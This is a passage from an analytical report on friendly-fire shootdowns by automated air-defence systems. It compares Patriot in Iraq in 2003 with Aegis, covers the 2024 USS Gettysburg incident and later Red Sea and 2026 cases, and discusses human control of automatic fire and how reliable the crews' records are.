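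Scharre adds that the decision fell to a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training, who first asked other batteries by radio whether they could see the missile, and none could. The British inquiry calls the battery "autonomous" because it was cut off, not because it fired automatically. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio.

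IFF had failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's transponder probably lost power, and the cockpit might not have displayed the fault. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The missing codes made no difference if the transponder had no power at all.

The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also too broad. They covered missiles used worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have, and a jet descending to land fitted them. The inquiry found that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

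According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence, within the rules of engagement and without negligence. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed those rules, but it listed the rules among eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot.

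About a day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The pilot fired a radar-homing missile and disabled the battery. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot may have mistaken the battery for an Iraqi system and "did the right thing". Keeping a ship's fire inhibit switch at red would not remove this danger, because a friendly pilot may attack a radar that seems to be targeting the aircraft, even if the ship's weapons cannot fire.

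After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could still track and classify targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Scharre reports that batteries also switched to manual mode against anti-radiation missiles but stayed in automatic against ballistic missiles, since friendly aircraft were not thought to resemble them.

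On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when Patriot operators saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. According to Hawley, it was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptors flew towards the false track, searched for a target with their own seekers and found White's jet.

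NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, based on the official summary, reports instead that two batteries misidentified the jet itself as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers broke launch procedures. The Defense Science Board also says the aircraft was classified as a ballistic missile. Hawley's account is more convincing because it explains how a jet in level flight could be hit by a weapon aimed at something on a steep arc, and he led the Army's later study of how crews supervise Patriot. If he is right, better identification would not have saved White, since Scharre reports that the F/A-18 was answering IFF and appeared on Patriot's radar as an aircraft. To prevent the shootdown, someone had to doubt the missile track or remember what the launchers would do when they became ready.

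An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Scharre writes that nobody was found at fault in either shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with that recommendation and with the broken procedures. The public record remains thin, and Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on White's death, according to a Washington Post report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

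### Who makes the rules and who uses them

Scharre and Kahn and colleagues both conclude that the Army and the Navy governed similar machines very differently.

| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the firing rules | Designers, years in advance | The ship's own officers and senior sailors, with the captain's approval |
| Who activates them | Operators, choosing among a few modes | The captain, or an officer with the captain's written authority |
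| Experience of the decision-maker | A second lieutenant just out of training, in the Tornado case | Eighteen years and three earlier Aegis ships, in Galluch's case |
| Training | Short, with an emphasis on set drills | Costly and demanding, with regular practice at sea |
| Default | The machine engages | A person decides |

The Navy's clearest advantage is that each ship can write its own rules. The Tornado's crew died partly because Patriot used one description for every anti-radiation missile in the world. A ship's doctrine review board is supposed to prevent this by fitting each statement to the local threat. The difference is technological as well as organisational, because Aegis lets a crew set its own conditions, while Patriot crews could only choose a mode for each kind of target. With the same software, even a more careful Army would have had to ask someone else to narrow the criteria.

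The comparison of experience favours the Navy unfairly because it matches a ship's captain, who authorises the rules, with the most junior officer in the Patriot story, who had to decide on a single shot. Junior sailors also do much of the identification on a ship, and the captain depends on their reports. The captain of Vincennes was experienced and still shot down an airliner.

Patriot's default had a sound reason. The system engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would call for a largely automatic design, but found this design poorly suited to a war with few missiles and thousands of friendly flights. The Navy's default carries the opposite risk. Montgomery points out that crews learn in peacetime to trust human judgement over the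 machine, but may have to trust the machine to survive in war.

A default that leaves the decision to fire with a person helps only if that person really makes a decision. Someone had to approve the shot at the Tornado, and did. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

### The risk in 41,000 flights

Bad rules and poor training explain how each shootdown happened, but the Defense Science Board also pointed to the scale of the operation to explain why there were any at all. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in 30 days, and there were about 60 Patriot fire units. Each unit could in principle track every flight, giving 60 × 41,000, or about 2.5 million, chances for a mistake. If each carried a one-in-a-million chance of a wrongful shot, the expected number of shootdowns would be about 2.5, and the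 chance of at least one would be 91 percent.

The real number of encounters was lower, because no battery could see the whole of Iraq. The number of batteries is also uncertain. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* gives a figure of 54. But the argument does not depend on exact figures, because even a very small chance of error makes an accident likely if it is repeated often enough.

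A rate per flight can be calculated without knowing which units could see which aircraft. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500, but two events are too few for a precise estimate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 5,700 to one in 170,000.

Patriot wrongly fired on few of the war's 41,000 friendly flights, but these shots made up a large share of its engagements because there were only nine missiles to shoot at. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, of which two, or 18 percent, were fratricides. Scharre gives 25 percent, but that figure includes the F-16 incident, in which no Patriot fired. Keeping the friendly share of engagements to 1 percent would have required no more than one wrongful shot in about 450,000 friendly flights, and even the lowest plausible rate is much higher than that.

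The calculation wrongly treats mistakes as independent. A faulty classification rule applies to every descending jet, and weak IFF affects every battery. The Defense Science Board reported that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Coyle said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests had found related communication problems as far back as the early 1990s.

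The Navy shared some of these weaknesses. The board found that the air defence network, which included Aegis, Patriot and the Air Force's radar aircraft, did not reliably pass tracks from one system to another. An Aegis captain may therefore lack the report that would identify a friendly jet, even with better rules and a better crew.

### Two theories of accidents

Researchers who study dangerous technology disagree about whether good organisation can prevent accidents like these.

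In his normal accident theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents whatever their operators do. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresees. They are also tightly coupled, which means one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Any particular chain of failures is unlikely, but there are so many possible chains that one will eventually occur.

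High-reliability theory starts from organisations that seem to defy this prediction, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, two of the theory's best-known proponents, attribute these organisations' safety to constant wariness and close attention to small errors. Their staff also practise a great deal in their working conditions.

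If Perrow is right, Aegis will have accidents of its own once ships use it intensively, caused by combinations that no review board has tested. If the high-reliability theorists are right, the Navy should have fewer accidents with Aegis than the Army has with Patriot for the same exposure, and the Army could have avoided its losses by acting on early warnings.

The Tornado shootdown fits high-reliability theory well. According to Scharre, operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army neither fixed the fault nor taught crews about it. An organisation that took near misses seriously would have done both.

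The F/A-18 shootdown looks more like a normal accident. The batteries were strung out along the road to Baghdad instead of spread over an area, which may have caused their radars to interfere with each other. No one had planned for a false missile track of this kind. Commanders had introduced the standby order to prevent another fratricide, but it contributed to the shootdown because it turned a routine instruction to get ready into an order to fire. An Aegis crew creates the same risk if it leaves an Auto-Special statement active behind a red key, because someone who turns the key to green just to be prepared could launch a missile unintentionally.

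Hawley uses both theories. He calls the shootdowns normal accidents, and also says that Patriot units did not meet the standard for a high-reliability organisation in 2003 or in 2017. The two claims are consistent if good organisation lowers the accident rate but cannot bring it to zero. Normal accident theory is hard to test, though, because any accident seems to confirm it, and a long period without one can always be taken to mean that it has not happened yet.

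The best evidence for the high-reliability side comes from submarines. Scharre cites an admiral's testimony that the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. The Navy then introduced a strict programme of inspection and certification, and by 2003 it had lost no certified submarines. At the old rate, it would have lost about 13. Better submarine design must explain part of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

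The political scientist Scott Sagan expected high-reliability theory to explain why no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident, but he found a long series of close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better. A clean record can therefore depend a good deal on luck, and the near misses that would show whether this is true of Aegis ships are mostly not public.

### How much the Navy's record proves

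Scharre's case for the Navy rests partly on the fact that no Aegis ship had a similar accident in the nearly thirty years after Vincennes. Patriot's two shootdowns came in a month of war, so a fair comparison has to account for how differently the two systems were used in those periods.

Patriot crews were defending against ballistic missiles, which leave less time for a decision than most threats to a ship. They worked under some of the busiest airspace in the world, and the battery that hit the Tornado was working with an unfamiliar battalion. Aegis crews spent most of those thirty years at peace. They tracked thousands of aircraft but rarely faced a saturation attack.

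Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft in 20,500 flights in Iraq. An Aegis fleet would need about 61,500 friendly flights within range of an active statement, with weapons enabled and no wrongful shot, to show with 95 percent confidence that Auto-Special is safer than Patriot was. Since captains rarely activate such statements, thirty years may have produced only a small fraction of that number.

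The Navy deserves some credit for the low exposure, because captains chose to leave the statements off. Its record of avoiding friendly fire is good evidence for that policy, but much weaker evidence that the review boards and the tests with the key at red would protect a friendly jet once a captain had activated the statements in a real attack.

High-reliability theory gives a reason for caution here because it attributes safety to constant practice in real conditions. Carrier crews launch and land aircraft every day. Aegis crews practise tracking and identifying aircraft daily, but not firing on a dozen missiles while their own fighters return. Their performance can decline even at tasks they practise. When USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy fighter in 2024, investigators found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Air Force Times.

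### What the Army changed

Hawley doubted that the Army could copy the Navy's methods, which would be the obvious remedy if they work. He told Scharre that the Navy had spent a lot of money after Vincennes on learning how to use Aegis more safely, and that its crews use the system every day, which shows them how good they are. Patriot crews mostly watch their screens, even when deployed, and train in what he called a "sham environment".

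The Army's incentives also discourage harder training. It judges Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they have ready, so a commander who makes the course more demanding may end up with too few. Routine postings then move people on before they become proficient. Hawley told Scharre that the Army was "too sloppy an organization" for the rigour such systems need. This is one man's opinion, and the Army had ignored his advice for years, but its own 2003 board of inquiry had also criticised the Army's reliance on rote drills.

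The quickest change after White's death was that the Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast to wait for approval, so the order in effect removed Patriot from the war. The rule did no harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, but this also meant it was never tested under attack. The Air Force still held the authority to approve shots when Hawley wrote in 2017.

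The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control over the system. The British wanted every aircraft to confirm after take-off that its IFF was working, which would have caught the Tornado's fault if it was present by then. They also asked for a cockpit warning that covered every way the transponder could fail.

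The Army added more oversight of engagement decisions. Its instructors began to use cases like those of 2003 and to teach crews how to question the computer's classification of a track. Hawley thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system is sometimes wrong. But training did not become much longer, and crews still had incidents like those in Iraq during operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

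Crowded airspace is dangerous whichever system is in use. On 1 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. Early accounts disagreed about the weapon. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* reported that most people suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, while anonymous sources in The Wall Street Journal blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. If a jet was responsible, the mistake may have been made by a pilot rather than an automatic system.

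## The Gettysburg shootdown and combat in the Red Sea

In late 2023, Houthi forces in Yemen began attacking ships in and around the Red Sea, which brought Aegis ships into sustained combat, something they had lacked since Vincennes. About fourteen months into that fighting, on the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The first missile destroyed its target just after the two crew members ejected, and the second narrowly missed.

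The Navy published a 152-page investigation a year later. It was the most heavily redacted of four reports released that day on mishaps during Truman's deployment, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The published findings explain fairly well how the crew lost track of friendly aircraft, but not how the crew had set the ship's combat computer.

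### A cruiser outside the plan

Gettysburg directed air defence for Truman's strike group, so its crew needed to know which aircraft around the carrier were friendly. But the cruiser had rejoined the group in the Red Sea only three days earlier. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, it had operated with the group on just seven of the previous 45 days. Based on figures in Air Force Times, the cruiser and the carrier spent a little over 40 percent of their time at sea together over the whole deployment. They were therefore together less than usual in the weeks before the fighting, when joint practice would have been most useful.

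A strike group official told investigators that the ships had also never held a group exercise at sea longer than two days. The crews worked through a list of tasks and had no time to repeat the ones that went badly.

Gettysburg's crew took no part in planning the group's first air strikes on Yemen, launched at about 5 p.m. on 21 December. (Times are in Greenwich time, three hours behind the Red Sea.) The carrier's air wing had prepared a briefing on air defence, but the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it, and some units never received it.

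The Houthis then retaliated with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the group expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to hunt them. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change surprised him and that he called his superiors to voice concern. The change put friendly jets in the same airspace as the incoming missiles and made any earlier list of expected returns unreliable.

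### How friendly jets became unknown tracks

Nearly every source that could have identified the jets was degraded that night. The table combines the faults that TWZ and Air Force Times describe.

| Source of identification | Condition that night |
|---|---|
| IFF | Failed intermittently, and sometimes did not display encrypted Mode 5 replies |
| Link 16 | Down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m., with numerous other losses in the days and hours before the launches |
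| Gettysburg's radar | Reduced coverage while the ship's helicopter landed, until shortly before the launches |
| Radar aircraft overhead | An E-2D Hawkeye from the carrier, with radar problems of its own |
| Flight plans | Changed after take-off, when strike jets became defenders |
| Voice radio | Some messages went unacknowledged, and the carrier and cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information |

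The long Link 16 outage probably did not cause the shootdown by itself, because the link came back more than two hours before Gettysburg fired. The investigators also listed a fault in the messages that aircraft send over the link to report their own positions. With a fault like this, the network can appear to work while a particular friendly jet is missing from it.

The IFF faults were more dangerous because they were intermittent. Some replies on the screen were out of date, and others did not match the tracks from Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network through which ships pool their radar data. A crew that sees no IFF replies at all soon suspects the equipment, but when IFF fails only sometimes, other aircraft still answer normally and one that doesn't answer looks suspicious.

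According to The Washington Times, the watch in the combat information center changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. The Super Hornets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, despite "multiple data points" that should have marked them as friendly.

The helicopter landing may have made this worse. When the ship restored full radar coverage, jets already close to the carrier could have appeared as new tracks, which the crew would have had to identify from the beginning. Public accounts do not establish that this happened, but it would explain why aircraft that had been flying for hours were still unidentified in the last minutes.

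The crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, when at least three friendly jets were still airborne. They were in effect setting the number of friends in the earlier identification calculation to zero. By that reasoning, every inbound track that fitted the pattern of a missile had to be one, and a missing IFF reply seemed to confirm it.

The crew changed its identification of the two jets from "unknown" to Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. The mistake had some basis, since cruise missiles had been flying towards the group that night and a jet coming in to land also flies towards the carrier. Public accounts do not give the speeds and altitudes shown on Gettysburg's screens, so it is unclear how closely the jets resembled missiles.

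*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a Station HYPO blog commentary from before the investigation's release, blames the shootdown on the shared radar network, which it says was down that night. It argues that a working network would have made the shootdown impossible. That claim is too strong, because pooled radar data show where an aircraft is but do not by themselves show whose it is.

The blog also says the ship automatically sends an IFF query before firing and cannot shoot at a track that gives a valid Mode 5 reply. When a jet's reply doesn't get through, the crew sees an unknown track and, if the blog is right, the ship is also no longer blocked from firing at it.

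### Two launches in about a minute

The first Super Hornet had been refuelling other aircraft. Its crew saw Gettysburg launch a missile at about 11:25 p.m. and assumed the target was a drone they had been looking for. Then the missile reached the top of its climb and turned towards them. The crew ejected, and the pilot, hanging from a parachute, heard the missile explode.

The second jet had recently taken fuel from the first and was about a minute behind it. Its crew saw the explosion, then saw another missile leave the cruiser and turn toward them. The pilot lit the afterburners, and the crew held off ejecting for a moment as the missile's motor burned out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, or about 100 feet according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Gettysburg also targeted a third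 Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

The second missile seems more likely to have missed than to have been aborted by somebody on the cruiser, although The Washington Times reports that it "deactivated before impact". The aircrew said it ran out of thrust, kept following them and fell into the sea behind them, and the published timeline contains no abort order.

Some people in the strike group recognised the mistake almost at once. At 11:25 the group's legal officer noticed blue symbols, which mark friendly forces, on what others had identified as a missile. Somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain, who supervised the watch, gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off an engagement for almost five minutes. TWZ also reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard.

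Only about the first minute of that delay could have affected the second jet. A prompt order might have prevented the second launch or given the crew a chance to abort the missile in flight. During the other four minutes, the third jet and any other friendly aircraft still in the air were in danger.

The blue symbols also show that information identifying the jets existed somewhere in the group while Gettysburg's crew was treating them as missiles. The people who were right did not reach the firing ship, as also happened when Vincennes shot down an airliner while the crew of the nearby frigate Sides judged it harmless. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but it helps only if somebody says it in time and the firing ship's crew hears it.

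### Was the fire automatic?

No public account of the investigation identifies the Aegis setting in use or any active doctrine statement. Both may have been redacted. The available evidence suggests that a person decided to fire. The investigators wrote of the captain's "decision to shoot" and "decision to engage", and concluded that the decision was wrong. That language fits Manual, Semi-Auto or Auto SM better than Auto-Special.

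The account of the third jet supports this reading. An article that appears to be from Business Insider, reposted by Ubirata Online, states that the cruiser targeted the aircraft but "never pulled the trigger". If Auto-Special had been active and the key at green, the computer would have fired without waiting for the crew. The account fits a crew that had prepared an engagement and was waiting for a decision.

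Neither clue is conclusive. A captain who turns the key while an Auto-Special statement is active has also decided to engage, and the third jet may not have met every condition in the statement. But nothing in the public record shows that the ship fired automatically, and the Gettysburg case should not count as an accident caused by Auto-Special.

The computer may have contributed at an earlier step, because identification statements can label tracks automatically. It isn't public whether a statement or a sailor labelled the jets "unknown", or who then changed the label to "cruise missile". If a bad identification statement contributed, the Navy could correct it on every ship within days, whereas a sailor's misjudgement would call for training.

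Breaking Defense reports that the investigators blamed people throughout the ship's chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of its technology. Air Force Times quotes the more precise finding of an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. The crew could make this mistake just by treating the lack of an answer as reliable, even if the computer never gave a wrong one. Requiring a person to approve each shot gave the jets little protection because that person depended on the same faulty equipment as the computer would have.

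An Auto-Special statement might have led to a better or worse outcome. If it had covered unknown tracks, only its speed and altitude limits could have saved the jets. Limits that excluded an aircraft about to land would have spared them even with IFF out of action, but under a broad statement the ship would have fired on all three.

### The captain and the strike group

The investigators put most of the blame on the captain. According to Task & Purpose, they judged his decision to engage against all the information available to him, called it "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that people at several levels could have prevented it. They concluded that he understood the situation poorly and that his team in the combat information center could not help him regain his grasp of it.

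There is a good case for that judgement, because the equipment faults had lasted for weeks and the investigators thought the captain had been able to understand and reduce the risk from them. A captain who knew that IFF was unreliable could have required other evidence before firing on an unknown track near the carrier.

The investigators' finding can be disputed because "available" covers information that never reached him. The sailors who should have told him about the fault did not know of it, and his staff believed the friendly aircraft were all aboard. The investigators also accepted that he did not control some of the earlier decisions that constrained him. Their finding is easier to defend as a judgement on how he had prepared his ship than on the last seconds before launch, when he may have had very little reason to doubt what he was hearing.

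The Navy's official summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), assigns responsibility more widely, citing too little training between the cruiser and the group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, firmly if necessary, when a senior officer seems to be making a mistake.

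Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk the group had accumulated from the combination of faulty equipment and limited proficiency. This is the most useful finding for other commanders, because each weakness was tolerable on its own. A ship with unreliable IFF can rely on a well-rehearsed crew and a good flight plan, and a crew new to the group can rely on its equipment, but Gettysburg could do neither.

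It is hard to tell what happened to the people involved, because the Navy removed their names from the report and has not published any punishments. A senior officer did tell reporters that the Navy had taken action "across all the operators involved". *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) reports that Hodges had finished his tour when he handed over the ship at sea on 30 January 2025. News reports often state that the Navy relieved him that month, which sounds like a dismissal, but the Navy also uses "relieved" for a routine handover to a successor.

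The Navy treated Truman's own captain differently, dismissing him for a loss of confidence within days of the carrier's collision with a merchant ship in February 2025. According to the official summary, the collision injured nobody. Details of the shootdown had leaked on to social media, and investigators found that some aircrew were already upset because they saw no accountability for it and no action to stop it happening again.

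### Software fixes and new training

Between the shootdown and December 2025, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem existed "across the board", not just on cruisers. The fighting, which involved more than 30 US surface warships, had exposed several software faults that put crews at risk.

If many ships had this defect and only one shot down a friendly jet, other checks usually made up for it or the ships were lucky. The shared defect also linked the ships' risks, because a captain who asked a neighbouring ship to confirm an identity might have been asking a crew whose equipment failed in the same way.

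Gettysburg was the first cruiser to emerge from a long modernisation programme, and TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* called it the most advanced operational ship of its class. American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025) noted that the ship had only recently returned to sea. An upgrade gives a crew better sensors and weapons, but it also adds connections between systems that nobody has yet tested in combat.

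The Navy also started 15 training initiatives, led by its development centre for surface and mine warfare. Most of their content is not public. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of units. A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is responsible for making sure future training includes lessons from accidents.

The software work should make IFF replies appear more reliably, but it does not ensure that the next watch learns of a fault. That requires a better handover or a display that marks doubtful data. Officials did not say whether the changes include such a display, though the experiments on identification aids suggest it would help more than a general warning.

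Training can teach sailors to challenge a captain, but it cannot easily make up for time away from the rest of the group. Ships in a busy region often have to separate, as Gettysburg did, and the Navy still had 18,000 unfilled positions at sea when it released the report. The official who described the lessons to Breaking Defense could not promise that the Navy had fixed everything. The public record does not yet include a test of the repaired software and the new training together, with friendly jets returning during a simulated attack.

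### The German frigate Hessen and an American drone

An allied warship had already fired on an American aircraft over the Red Sea. On 26 February 2024, the German frigate Hessen, on a European Union mission to protect shipping, launched two missiles at a US MQ-9 Reaper, a large surveillance and attack drone. Both missiles failed because of technical faults, according to German press reports, and the drone flew on. The Ubirata Online article mentions the episode in its account of Gettysburg.

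The German defence ministry said that the crew could not identify the drone and had asked allies in the area whether it was theirs. None claimed it, so the ship fired. The drone was reportedly flying for an American operation separate from the missions protecting ships.

The crew looked for evidence outside its own sensors by asking allied headquarters, which an automatic rule cannot do. Nobody who answered knew about the drone, and the crew took the lack of a claim as a sign that it was hostile, even though the check covered only the people they had asked. This is the same error as reading too much into a missing IFF reply.

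Hessen does not use Aegis, and public accounts do not describe how its combat system was set, so the case adds nothing to the evidence about doctrine statements. It does show that the danger in the Red Sea was not limited to one ship or navy. The incident could easily have been more serious, since the drone probably survived only because the missiles did not work. The next day, Hessen shot down two Houthi drones.

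### Successful defences and the time available

Most engagements in the Red Sea went as the crews intended. Houthi forces tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times between October 2023 and the Gettysburg shootdown, according to a chart in the investigation that Air Force Times describes. No public report from that period shows a hit on a US warship.

The attack of 9 January 2024 is the best test of whether crews could tell friendly aircraft from threats. US Central Command said that jets from the carrier USS Dwight D. Eisenhower, three American destroyers and the British destroyer HMS Diamond shot down 18 drones, two anti-ship cruise missiles and a ballistic missile. Friendly fighters were therefore in the air while several ships were firing, and no friendly aircraft was lost. The crews managed this at least once, after about two months together in the region.

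Other successes involved much less pressure. *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time* (Correll, 2023) reports that when the destroyer shot down a drone in December 2023, officials were not sure whether the ship was its target. The crew acted in self-defence because the drone was heading towards them. That was enough to justify firing, but it is unclear whether the ship would have been harmed if they had waited.

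Nobody has published measurements of how long crews took to decide whether to shoot. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then the Navy's commander in the Middle East, gave an estimate of the time available to the CBS programme 60 Minutes in February 2024. He said a captain has between 9 and 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot at an incoming ballistic missile. This is well below the 35 seconds that the earlier calculation allowed for each decision, so a crew could decide that quickly only if they had settled most of the decision beforehand.

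On 30 January 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down, CNN reported, citing US officials. The reports did not give the gun's mode, but it was probably automatic, because a missile crosses the last mile too quickly for a person to react reliably.

If so, this is the best combat evidence for automatic fire at sea since 2023. It supports automatic fire by a gun that does not use doctrine statements, at very short range, where friendly aircraft are rare. It is little help in judging an Auto-Special statement that launches missiles at targets ten miles away.

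### Iran and the incidents of 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 put Aegis ships under attack again. The destroyer USS Spruance shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during a twelve-month deployment that ended in November, according to *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026).

An average that low fits the practice Captain Galluch described of leaving weapons statements inactive until a heavier attack. The Navy's account does not describe any settings, however, so the average does not show that Spruance followed this practice.

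In September, Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed that its ballistic missiles had struck two US destroyers (Naval Today, *Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US Navy destroyers*, 2026). The claim is weak evidence of a hit because it comes from one side in the war. If true, it would weaken the case for keeping people in each firing decision only if an investigation found that the crews had responded too slowly, rather than run out of interceptors or missed.

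No report has emerged of a warship firing on friendly forces in 2026, and the known cases involve other weapons. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three F-15Es in March, and a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. A day later, *US F-16 crashes near Iran* (Bickerton, 2026) listed three competing explanations: Iranian air defences, another American F-16, or a fault in the plane. US Central Command's preliminary investigation then found that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

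Central Command said the F-16 incident followed several drone and missile threats against ships and US forces in the area. The Gettysburg and Kuwaiti shootdowns also happened during or soon after attacks. This pattern fits the concern about friendly aircraft and missiles sharing the same airspace, whoever is firing. However, officials have not explained how the F-16 became a target or said whether the other aircraft fired.

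The Pentagon has since replaced the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", Frank (2026) reported in *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*. The new term covers any engagement of US or allied forces by friendly units. Anyone counting these incidents in future will have to search for both terms.

### What a run of successes can show

The Red Sea record is good evidence that crews can stop the kind of attack they faced there. There was no known hit in 200 attempts, so if each attempt carried the same independent risk, the chance of a hit was probably below 1.5 percent. But some of those drones and missiles would have missed anyway, and others may have had no specific target. Most of the attacks were also small, and a larger raid could overwhelm a crew that had handled every smaller one.

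A carrier can also lose aircraft while maneuvering to avoid a hit. In April 2025, Truman turned sharply to evade a ballistic missile while sailors were moving aircraft on board, and a Super Hornet and its tow tractor fell into the sea.

The record is much less informative about the danger to friendly forces, because counting lost aircraft understates the number of wrong decisions. Gettysburg targeted three friendly jets and fired on two, and Hessen fired on a friendly drone. The two ships launched four missiles in total and destroyed one aircraft, a jet hit by Gettysburg. A count of losses also omits any friendly track that a crew prepared to engage but recognised in time.

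The share of shots fired at friendly aircraft depends on the period counted. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* cites a US official who said that Truman's group destroyed two cruise missiles and two attack drones around the time of the shootdown. If those four were the only real targets engaged, a third of the targets that night were friendly. In January 2025, Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, the commander of the Navy's surface forces, said that its ships had fired about 220 defensive missiles over fifteen months of the campaign. Gettysburg's two shots at friendly aircraft would be just under 1 percent of that total.

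Neither figure measures the risk to a pilot, which depends on how many friendly flights passed within range of a ship that was ready to fire. The Navy has not published that number. If it were 20,000, a number used here only for illustration, one shootdown would be about the same rate as Patriot's in Iraq. But with only one shootdown in 20,000 flights, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 3,600 to one in 790,000, so the Red Sea record is not enough to conclude that ships are safer than Patriot batteries were.

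The Red Sea combat record can show even less about automatic fire. Judging it would require the Navy to publish the setting used in each engagement and the friendly tracks that met the conditions of each active statement. Missiles shot down by manual fire are evidence about the people who fired, so a captain could not rely on that evidence when activating an Auto-Special statement.

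## Who may authorise automatic fire, and whether it counts as human control

A captain who activates an Auto-Special statement acts on authority from higher command. Rules of engagement and the air defence commander's instructions limit that authority from day to day, and a Pentagon directive governs the weapon. None of these sets the speed or altitude limits in a statement, so much of the protection for friendly aircraft still depends on the captain.

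### Orders from above the ship

The standing US rules of engagement give every unit commander the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. This includes defending other US forces nearby, but defending an ally or a merchant ship requires separate permission.

An officer can judge hostile intent partly from how an aircraft reacts to a warning, but a doctrine statement has to define it in numbers and labels. A captain who activates a doctrine statement decides in advance that any track within its limits will count as hostile, even if the track is a friendly jet.

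In a carrier group, the air and missile defence commander sets the weapon control order and coordinates which ship fires. For a whole region, an area air defence commander sets the identification rules and lays out safe routes for returning aircraft. Higher commanders can also take the decision to fire away from a unit, as the Air Force did with Patriot in 2003.

A radio message that changes these orders does not change statements already active. If the commander moves from weapons free to weapons tight, someone on each ship has to deactivate or rewrite every Auto-Special statement that covers unknown tracks.

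### How Directive 3000.09 treats ship defence

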